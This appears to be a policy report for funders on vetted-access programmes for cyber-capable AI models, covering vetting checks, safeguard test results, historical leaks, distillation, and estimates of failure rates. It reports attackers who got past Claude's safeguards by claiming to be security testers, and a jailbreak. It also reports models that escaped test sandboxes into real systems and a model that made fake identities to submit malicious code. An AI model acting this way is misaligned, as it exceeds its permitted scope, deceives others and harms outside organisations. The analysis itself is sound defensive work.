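Anthropic mostly checks applicants' identity for Defense Access. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Anthropic learns who an applicant is from these checks, but little about what she intends. Still, an attacker may hesitate to give her real name to a company that records her requests.

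Red Team Access is for people whose job is to attack, with permission, so Anthropic wants evidence that the job is real. A company's own red team, meaning staff who simulate attacks on their employer, has to provide:

- proof of a security programme, such as a current certificate from a security audit or a paid scheme for rewarding flaw-finders that has run for at least a year
- the name of the team and its leader, and roughly how many people are in it
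- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- professional certifications, published work or a redacted report from an earlier test

A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one strong proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and two certified testers. It also needs a client reference or a redacted document from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

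Checking evidence of an organisation's past would probably stop an opportunist, because a criminal who wants to use this month's model won't want to spend a year building a plausible company. An intelligence service could easily build one, and might already own one. The evidence also can't show that an honest firm has hired a dishonest tester, because it covers the organisation's past.

Applicants for Specialized Access have to show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what they can't do in the red-team tier. Running a power company doesn't qualify an applicant on its own. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government.

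Much of the remaining procedure protects honest users' accounts from thieves. Many programs connect to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, so anyone who copies the key can use the model as if they were the customer. Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic won't allow long-lived keys in this tier at all. It will also require phishing-resistant login, which uses a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture, such as a hardware key. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

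The upper two tiers already require phishing-resistant login, background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on outgoing network connections. Anthropic's instructions on keys for these tiers contradict each other. In the application checklist, Anthropic tells organisations to replace keys at least every seven days, but in the setup guide it tells them to turn keys off.

Anthropic enforces some of these rules in software. In its developer console, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Every administrator counts towards the user caps, and if an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose access until it removes someone. For background checks, by contrast, the organisation attests that it has them in place. A funder who borrows this list for a grant agreement would benefit from noting beside each item whether anyone can check it.

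Members also have to let Anthropic retain data about their use so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from retention for the company's strongest models can use the programme internally without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage that they control. Some defenders have good reasons to want this, since the data can include the results of penetration tests. But the exemption reduces what Anthropic can examine after something goes wrong.

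Anthropic added Claude Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers of the programme in November. It says that Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model with stricter safeguards, blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor without being easier to misuse. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Claude Enterprise customers can get Mythos 5.2 scans through Claude Security without joining the programme. Both changes mean that fewer people need vetting. In December, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams on a government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Because of high demand, red-team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target.

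### What remains when the filters are off

To test how effective its safeguards remain in each tier, Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times under each configuration.

Without programme access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the defence tier's settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the red-team settings, they blocked none; 34 attempts succeeded and 16 failed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the model's success rate with no safeguards at all as 67.6%, close to the 68% with the red-team settings.

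On tasks like these, the red-team safeguards don't stop a malicious user who has gained access. Protection depends on whether Anthropic admitted the right people and whether it notices when one of them attacks a system without permission. This tier still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware, but an ordinary break-in at a company wouldn't necessarily trigger those blocks.

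In the defence tier, four successes in 50 is a low rate, but an attacker can try again. The test also counted only complete attacks. An attempt that the safeguards stopped halfway might still have given the user something useful, and they could finish the attack with another model. However, a user who is blocked repeatedly is easy to notice. In the red-team tier, reviewers get no such warning and have to find misuse among thousands of requests that are supposed to look like attacks.

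Ten challenges are too few to establish the exact rates, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The large difference between the tiers is harder to dismiss, especially since OpenAI found a similar jump between Blue and Red with a different kind of test. Both companies can rely mainly on safeguards to prevent misuse until users need to attack something, after which they have to rely mainly on vetting.

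### How vetting changes with scale

Checks that work well for 50 organisations can be inadequate for thousands. Suppose 1% of applicants are malicious and the checks catch 95% of them. These figures are invented because neither company publishes its own. Each application has a 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of being both malicious and successful. With *n* independent applications, the chance of admitting at least one attacker is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ.

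| Applicants | Attackers admitted, on average | Chance of admitting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 39.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.3% |

To bring the risk with 10,000 applicants back down to 2.5%, the checks would have to miss only one attacker in 4,000 instead of one in 20. Checks of identity documents and company records will probably never be that accurate, so a programme of this size should plan on having a few attackers among its members.

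The example probably overstates the risk from small programmes. Far fewer than 1% of the companies Anthropic invited to Glasswing are likely to have been fronts for criminals, whereas an open application form may attract them. The example also understates the risk from large programmes, because it counts each applicant only once. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who applied weekly would probably have access after 14 weeks. Real attempts aren't independent, because a reviewer can recognise someone she has turned down before, so a funder should ask whether the builder keeps a record of rejections.

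Counting applicants also understates how many people get access. A hundred organisations in the red-team tier could have 7,500 approved users between them. Any of those users could turn dishonest or have an account stolen, and the checks on the organisation wouldn't catch it.

Stricter checks also turn away more honest defenders. Of the 10,000 applicants in the example, 9,900 are honest. If the checks wrongly reject 5% of them, the programme turns away 495 defenders while letting in five attackers. If reviewers demanded more evidence, and so caught 99% of attackers but rejected 10% of honest applicants, they would admit one attacker on average and turn away 990 defenders. Whether the stricter checks are better depends on what one attacker could do with the tool.

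If each attacker can do only limited damage before someone closes the account, a large programme is no worse for its size than a small one, because the numbers of defenders and attackers grow together. The access test could then favour admitting thousands. But if a single bad member could ruin the whole programme, for example by copying the tool and publishing it, a larger programme is riskier. This is another reason to prefer a hosted service when the approved group is large. Where users must hold a copy, a few dozen well-known organisations may be the most a programme can safely admit.

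### Defenders who are left out

Both programmes favour large organisations, partly by design. Glasswing selected partners by how many people an attack on them could affect, which rules out a village water company. A company with an annual report and an audit certificate can also easily supply the red-team evidence. Independent researchers can't enter the upper tiers of either programme, however strong their records. IAPS's framework also tended to favour large organisations, because it made maturity a condition of access.

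A related complaint is that the AI companies help decide who wins in a market they also sell into. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A firm with the strongest models can offer tests that its rivals can't match. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Nothing in the public record shows either company refusing an applicant in order to hurt a competitor, but an applicant who suspected this would have nowhere obvious to appeal. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

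Approved defenders also have complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers said in November that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. OpenAI's own 2% figure supports these complaints for advanced requests, but it doesn't show that Blue is useless for the reviewing, patching and malware analysis that take up most defenders' time.

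OpenAI responds to the charge of picking winners by saying that it uses objective criteria and wants to serve legitimate defenders "large and small". Its Daybreak guide adds that no contract or purchase guarantees access. This is a decent answer for Daybreak Blue but less convincing for higher access tiers, because the guide also says that OpenAI considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Somebody at the company has to judge that, and a large security vendor will usually look better than a school district.

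Anthropic agrees that the current group is too small. In June it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It said the delay was because no developer that it knew of had made safeguards strong and precise enough for general release. Since October it has invited infrastructure operators of any size, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, to apply for Defense Access, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*. It expects many defensive teams to qualify.

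Permission alone won't do much for a regional hospital that lacks the staff to run the model and act on what it finds. Some defenders therefore need active help too, and both companies have started to provide it. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that sends engineers as well as models to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers training and technical support along with subsidised access.

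Anthropic also started a free scanning service for open-source projects. Like the output-only tools, it avoids much of the vetting problem, because confirming that someone maintains a project is much easier than judging whether to trust a stranger with a tool that writes exploits. A funder who wants to reach small defenders may get more from paying for scans and for people to make the repairs than from subsidising applications to a restricted tier. But small defenders would then depend on someone else to decide what to scan and when.

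### When a government cuts off access

A defender that passes every check can still lose access to the tool. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had just released. An order that broad would cut off attackers and approved foreign defenders alike, including ENISA, which had gained access through Glasswing that month.

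The suspension had evidently ended by October, when Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 inside security products and Mythos 5.1 to approved applicants. But defenders had little reason to expect a suspension. On 2 June, President Trump had signed a separate executive order that asked developers to voluntarily show new models to the government before release. IDM notes that the order expressly created no licensing or approval process.

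The obvious precaution for a European agency is a second supplier, and ENISA now has one. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists it among the users of OpenAI's cyber models, along with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. A second supplier would help if one company changed its terms or had an outage, but it would help much less against another export order, because both companies are American.

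Anthropic's top tier has a similar dependence, since the US government takes part in reviewing every application. American officials may know things that a company can't find out, such as whether an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. They may also weigh their own country's interests when a foreign electric utility wants to test its grid.

A funder supporting defenders outside the United States should therefore treat losing access as a separate risk from a leak. An applicant can reduce this risk by building a tool that works with several models, including at least one that the applicant can run on its own machines. That model will usually be weaker, so the applicant should be able to say which parts of the work it could still do.

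## Estimating how often access limits fail

Better vetting of partners probably couldn't have prevented the best-known leak from a restricted AI programme. A few outsiders reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. They got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers rather than through any of the roughly 50 organisations it had chosen as partners.

Access limits fail when attackers pose as defenders, someone steals the tool, rivals train their own models on its answers, or approved users make mistakes. A funder can't predict a particular leak, but past cases give a rough idea of how often leaks happen, how much harm they do and whether anyone can stop them.

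### Insiders and suppliers who share access

Most public information about the Mythos leak comes from Bloomberg, which cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The unauthorized users also showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. One of them reportedly worked as a contractor for Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that the group had used the model regularly for two weeks and still had access.

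Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. That statement doesn't cover how many people got in, when they started, what they did, or whether they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models, as the source claimed according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a short summary of an article in The Verge, says the group lost access after two weeks. If so, Anthropic acted at about the time the story came out.

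The group reportedly used Mythos for harmless jobs, such as building simple websites, to avoid Anthropic's notice (Tom's Hardware, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*). Monitoring for attacks would have found little. The public learned of the leak because the users talked to a reporter, which spies wouldn't have done.

In an interview for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), security executive David Lindner said a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He may be right about the risk, but the leak reportedly happened by a different route. A funder who counts only approved users will miss the contractors who help to build, host or test the model.

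Meta's LLaMA leaked almost as fast, and the leak was harder to reverse. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of this family of language models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete the ones people already had. The leak probably did little damage, since LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards and Meta made its successor widely available that July. If a stronger model had leaked, it would have been just as hard to get back.

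Microsoft has a much longer record of sharing dangerous information with a vetted group. Since October 2008, its Active Protections Program has told security companies about flaws shortly before patches come out, so they can prepare their products to block attacks. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-login feature appeared online within days of the patch, and it seemed to match what Microsoft had given its partners. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese firewall maker, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and announced in May that it had expelled the company.

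A suspected leak in 2025 was potentially more serious. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 7 July, a day before the first patches. Microsoft had started giving partners details of the flaws about two weeks earlier. The attacks eventually reached more than 400 organisations. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the details, and in August the company stopped giving some Chinese partners demonstration code. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew there were flaws to look for.

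Microsoft could end a company's membership, but the company would still know about any flaws Microsoft had already shared with it. A funder should expect the same problem with a project that sends detailed findings to a group of partners, even if the partners never use the model.

### Attackers who pass as defenders

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that they worked for a security company and were running defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and, over about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them.

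Nobody had vetted these customers, so the campaign doesn't count as a failure of a vetted programme. But attackers who already claim to be defenders when they talk to a model will presumably make the same claim on an application form.

The trade in ordinary Claude accounts gives some idea of how well identity checks would work. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China, so resellers there do good business. In one Beijing office building, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed people in Indonesia who had opened accounts and completed identity checks for buyers they never met. One worker earned about a dollar for an account. A student estimated she had recruited about 20 others.

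The ID and selfie checks in Anthropic's vetted programme could fail in the same way, because a stranger could be paid to pass them without knowing who will use the account. The questions about security work would be harder for that stranger, though perhaps not much harder with some coaching.

Checks on companies have a similar weakness. Resellers have set up shell companies in several regions to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud service, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*. Anthropic's one-year rule for small firms in the red-team tier may not stop them, because someone who already sells access for a living can register a company now and apply next year.

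A reseller's offer of a restricted model is still weak evidence of a leak, because the reseller may be selling a different model. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany audited 17 resale services and found that many secretly substituted other models, Tom's Hardware reports. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the real one scored nearly 84%.

### Stolen tools

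In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A batch released in April 2017 included EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, ransomware called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in England. The NotPetya malware followed in June, and US officials later estimated its damage at about $10 billion.

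NSA staff and contractors had authorized access, and the US government vets them more thoroughly than any AI company could vet its customers. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for at least five years. Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools, so people outside the investigation can't say how long the tools stayed secret. The agency couldn't withdraw the files once they were online.

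The outcome was better for Cobalt Strike, a commercial program on sale since 2012 that lets penetration testers imitate an intruder already inside a network. Its sellers screened buyers, but criminals were using it by 2016, and unlicensed copies became common in ransomware attacks. In March 2023, Microsoft, a health-sector security group and Fortra, which now owns the program, won a US court order against the servers behind those copies. Microsoft linked the copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024, an international police operation flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers, which shut down 593 of them within a week.

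Fortra, which sells the program, said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen online had fallen by 80% in two years. The count is Fortra's own, and some criminals had moved to other tools, so crime didn't necessarily fall too. Still, Fortra regained some control years after losing it, because an attacker needs a server to command the program and defenders can find that server. Stolen model weights can run on a private machine without exposing a server for defenders to find.

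### Rivals who copy a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but a rival can also use it to copy skills from a model without access to its weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. One laboratory, MiniMax, redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

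The volume then grew sharply. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, from over 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That is about 43,000 exchanges per account on average, compared with fewer than 700 in the February cases.

Approving only a small group of users makes copying on this scale difficult. If 75 users, the cap for an organisation in Anthropic's red-team tier, each sent 1,000 requests a day, they would need more than five years to match Alibaba's total. But the smallest campaign in the February report, by DeepSeek, involved only about 150,000 exchanges, which the same 75 users could match in two days at that rate. Nobody has published how many exchanges it takes to copy a useful hacking skill, so a low limit on each account's usage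 is a sensible precaution.

Safeguards may also have helped. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, the public version of Mythos, but turned to the older Opus 4.6 because Fable's defences were harder to get past. However, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot AI took "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The skills the agencies list for Moonshot include software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking. The omission is only partly reassuring, because Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

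*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that China's government rejects the accusations. Anthropic also has an interest in making them, since it competes with these laboratories and supports export controls against China. The agencies' advisory supports the accusations, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same companies. According to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers have also bought logs of other people's conversations with the models. Closing an account doesn't stop developers from using logs that have already been sold.

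### Approved tests that harmed outsiders

A trustworthy user can give a model a legitimate task and still lose control of what it does. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, Anthropic had found four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorization. The models were taking cybersecurity tests that should have kept them away from real targets. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the models had reached the open internet and that the same outside partner had built all four tests.

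In a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged this behaviour severe. The institute tests dangerous models as its job and would pass almost any vetting process.

Vetting covers the person who gives the instructions, but not how the model carries them out. An applicant whose tool can attack systems therefore needs to explain separately how the tool is contained, including which machines it can reach, who checks the connection before a test, and who can stop it. If the model causes harm while carrying out a vetted user's instructions, a funder should count the incident separately from the access limit's failure rate, because no attacker gained access.

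### Failures that can be ended

Anthropic's response to the June 2026 export order shows how quickly the owner of a hosted model can withdraw it. The company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and by Friday the US government had ordered it to exclude foreign users, partly because Amazon researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who reviewed the findings, said the output could help someone find flaws and write test scripts that could become exploits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026).

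Anthropic removed both models for everyone to make sure it complied with the order. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Closing individual accounts is much less disruptive than a shutdown of nearly three weeks, but it works only if the builder knows which accounts to close.

The cases differ in how much control the owner kept:

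| Case | Approved group | Time to first known failure | Known harm | Could the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations | Same day, reportedly | None reported | Yes |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Researchers who applied | About a week | Probably little | No |
| Microsoft's early warnings, since 2008 | About 100 companies by 2025 | Over three years | Attack code within days of a patch | Only for future warnings |
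| Cobalt Strike, since 2012 | Customers the seller had screened | Four years or less | Ransomware attacks, some on hospitals | Partly, years later |
| NSA tools, published 2016–17 | Staff and contractors, number secret | Unknown | Billions of dollars in damage | No |

An access limit that rarely fails can still be worse than one that fails often if the rare failures are permanent. Suppose a tool is valuable to attackers for two years, and a hosted version leaks 0.5 times a year on average. If the builder takes two weeks to notice each leak and close the account, attackers would get an average of about two weeks of access in total.

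A downloadable version leaks only a tenth as often, or 0.05 times a year. The chance of a leak over the two years is just under 10%, but after a leak, attackers keep the tool. If *r* is the yearly failure rate and *T* is the number of years, attackers have the tool for an average of

*T* − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / *r*

years. Here that is about 0.097 years, or five weeks, which is more than twice as long as for the hosted tool. To match the hosted version, the downloadable one would need a failure rate of about 2% a year. In practice it would probably need to do better still, because copied weights can spread to many attackers, while a misused account usually serves a few.

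The hosted tool has this advantage only if the builder notices leaks quickly. If each leak lasted six months instead of two weeks, attackers could expect about five months of access, far more than with the downloadable version. A funder should therefore examine how the builder would detect leaks as carefully as how it would prevent them.

Closing an account also doesn't undo what someone did with it. An attacker who spent two weeks collecting flaws in hospital software keeps the list, and a rival keeps the answers it collected for training. The builder can limit the harm by recording what each account received, so that it can at least warn the owners of the affected software.

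### Forming a rough failure rate

The simplest estimate of the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of programme-years, which is the sum of the years each comparable programme has run. If the rate is *r* failures a year and stays constant, a programme's chance of at least one failure in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*).

A funder first has to decide what counts as a failure. The Mythos leak should count even though the outsiders used the restricted model to build websites, because attackers in their position would have had the same access. Suspected failures should be counted separately. For Microsoft's programme, these include the SharePoint case and a similar investigation in 2021, after attacks on its Exchange email software.

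The White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed this to one unnamed person and couldn't establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House hadn't mentioned the suspicion during their discussions of the export controls.

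The table applies the method to Microsoft's programme, from October 2008 to October 2026, and to the two main AI programmes for cyber defenders, from their launches in February and April 2026 to early December. It assumes OpenAI's programme has had no failures.

| What is counted | Programme-years | Failures | Failures per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, established leak only | 18 | 1 | 0.06 | 5% |
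| Microsoft, with two suspected leaks | 18 | 3 | 0.17 | 15% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, reported leak only | 1.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, with suspected Chinese access | 1.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 74% |

These figures are very uncertain. With one failure in 18 years, the usual 95% range is about 0.001 to 0.31 failures a year. With one failure in a year and a half, it is about 0.02 to 3.7. The AI programmes probably leak more often than Microsoft's, since more people want what they offer, but a few months of data from two programmes isn't enough to establish that.

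The rate also probably changes over time, which the formula does not account for. Mythos Preview and LLaMA both leaked almost immediately, when curiosity was at its highest and the access arrangements were new. A programme that gets through its first few months without a leak may become safer, or it may become riskier as its membership grows.

For a new hosted tool with a few dozen member organisations, a reasonable starting estimate seems to be a 10% to 50% chance per year that the access limits fail. The estimate should be near the low end if few outsiders want the tool, and near the high end, or perhaps above it in the first year, if attackers would pay a lot for it.

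### Leaks nobody finds and programmes nobody writes about

A count of known failures misses every leak that stays secret. In 2019, the security company Symantec reported that a group it called Buckeye, which other researchers link to China, had used versions of the NSA's tools since at least March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. A count made from public information in July 2016 would have shown no failures. Symantec thought Buckeye might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack, which would not have required breaking into the agency.

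Official misuse reports have the same limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly encouraging for restricted access, but the report describes only the most notable cases that Anthropic detected. Far fewer people also had access to these models than to others, and some of the models became available only partway through the period.

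How many failures a builder can find also depends on which records it keeps. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for escaped tests because it still had them. In September, it introduced a system for business customers that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. Such monitoring may catch an attack as it happens, but nobody can search the conversations later for a kind of misuse it wasn't designed to detect.

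Leaving out programmes that never leak creates the opposite bias. Journalists don't write about a restricted tool that a dozen hospitals used for five years without trouble. Someone who counts famous leaks and divides by the combined age of the programmes involved will get a rate that is much too high. LLaMA alone, which failed after about a week, would give roughly 50 failures a year. A funder can reduce this bias by listing the programmes before looking up how they turned out. A large funder could start with all its own past grants.

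Both corrections fit into one formula:

corrected rate = known failures ÷ (share of failures that come to light × all programme-years)

Suppose a search finds four failures in programmes with 20 years of operation between them, a simple rate of 0.2 a year. If half of all failures become known, and similar programmes with no known failures add another 60 years, the corrected rate is 4 ÷ (0.5 × 80), or 0.1. If only a quarter become known and those programmes add just 20 years, it is 4 ÷ (0.25 × 40), or 0.4. These inputs are invented, and real ones would also be largely guesses, so it is safer to check whether a project still deserves funding at both ends of the range than to argue over which rate in between is right.

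The relevant denominator is also the number of tests that put a capable model near a live connection. It is probably much smaller than the total of 481 million transcripts, most of which presumably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. Dividing the four escaped tests by that total gives a rate of about one in 120 million, which can therefore mislead. The four cases also shared a builder, so they may reflect one repeated mistake instead of four independent ones.

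### Adjusting the rate for one applicant

A funder can estimate a yearly failure rate for each cause and add the rates together. For a hosted tool, the rates might be 0.10 failures a year through suppliers and insiders, 0.08 through false applicants and 0.02 through theft of the model weights. The total is 0.20, which implies an 18% chance of at least one failure in a year. The separate figures are no more certain than the total, but they help the funder decide which precautions are worth paying for. In this example, spending the whole security budget on protecting the weights would address only a tenth of the risk.

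An applicant's clean record is only weak evidence that its access limits work. If a programme has had no failures in *n* years, statisticians often use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the yearly rate. Two clean years are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 failures a year, even if the builder would have noticed every leak.

The funder can learn more from a drill. With the builder's agreement, a trusted tester uses an approved account as an outsider might, first for harmless work and then for something the programme forbids. The funder records how long the builder takes to notice and to close the account, and whether the builder can list everything the tester received. If nobody notices the harmless use, as apparently happened with Mythos, the funder should assume that some leaks will last for months.

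## Estimating how soon attackers get the same capability elsewhere

Even if a restricted tool never leaks, restricting it stops being useful once attackers can get an equally good tool elsewhere. Within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's release, a rival company's model did about as well on a government hacking test in May 2026. By the end of August, anyone could download a model that built exploits for part of Google's Chrome browser almost as often as Mythos Preview did.

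Defenders lose their head start when the tool leaks or attackers can get a substitute, whichever comes first. Substitutes are somewhat easier to predict than leaks, because developers announce their models and testers publish the scores.

### How capabilities spread

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time, as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. For example, training a program that sorts images into categories to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

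They write the relationship as

*p* = *f*(*i*)

where *i* is what a developer spends on computing power for training, *p* is the performance of the resulting model, and *f* improves over time. Any fixed level of performance needs less and less money, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A fixed budget also buys more and more performance, which they call the *performance effect*. The biggest spenders benefit from that too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and to have moved on by the time others catch up.

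Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show both effects. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, April 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it soon after. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*), then gave the figure as 3 of 10 in mid-May. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

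In July, an open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also managed it. Moonshot allegedly trained the model in part on Fable 5's answers. Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between steps 28 and 29.

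Ten attempts are too few for a difference of one or two successes to mean much, and nobody was defending the simulated network. But the order of events fits the theory. Less than four months passed between the first success by a restricted model and the first by a model whose maker was about to publish the weights. Meanwhile, the leading models improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, two new OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

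Leaders lose this advantage on tasks with a ceiling, a point beyond which a better model adds little. If a free model can already find every flaw in a small program, the owner of a stronger model has no head start on that program.

The formula also leaves out several relevant factors. Leading companies keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens their lead, while published weights and copied answers shorten it. Rivals can also concentrate on one skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, specifically trained its GLM-5.3 model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on security tasks. A funder who considers only a laboratory's general lag could badly misjudge its lag in hacking.

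### Published estimates of the lag

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's service. For a given open model, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months since a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, Zhipu's previous model, scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already reached 60.

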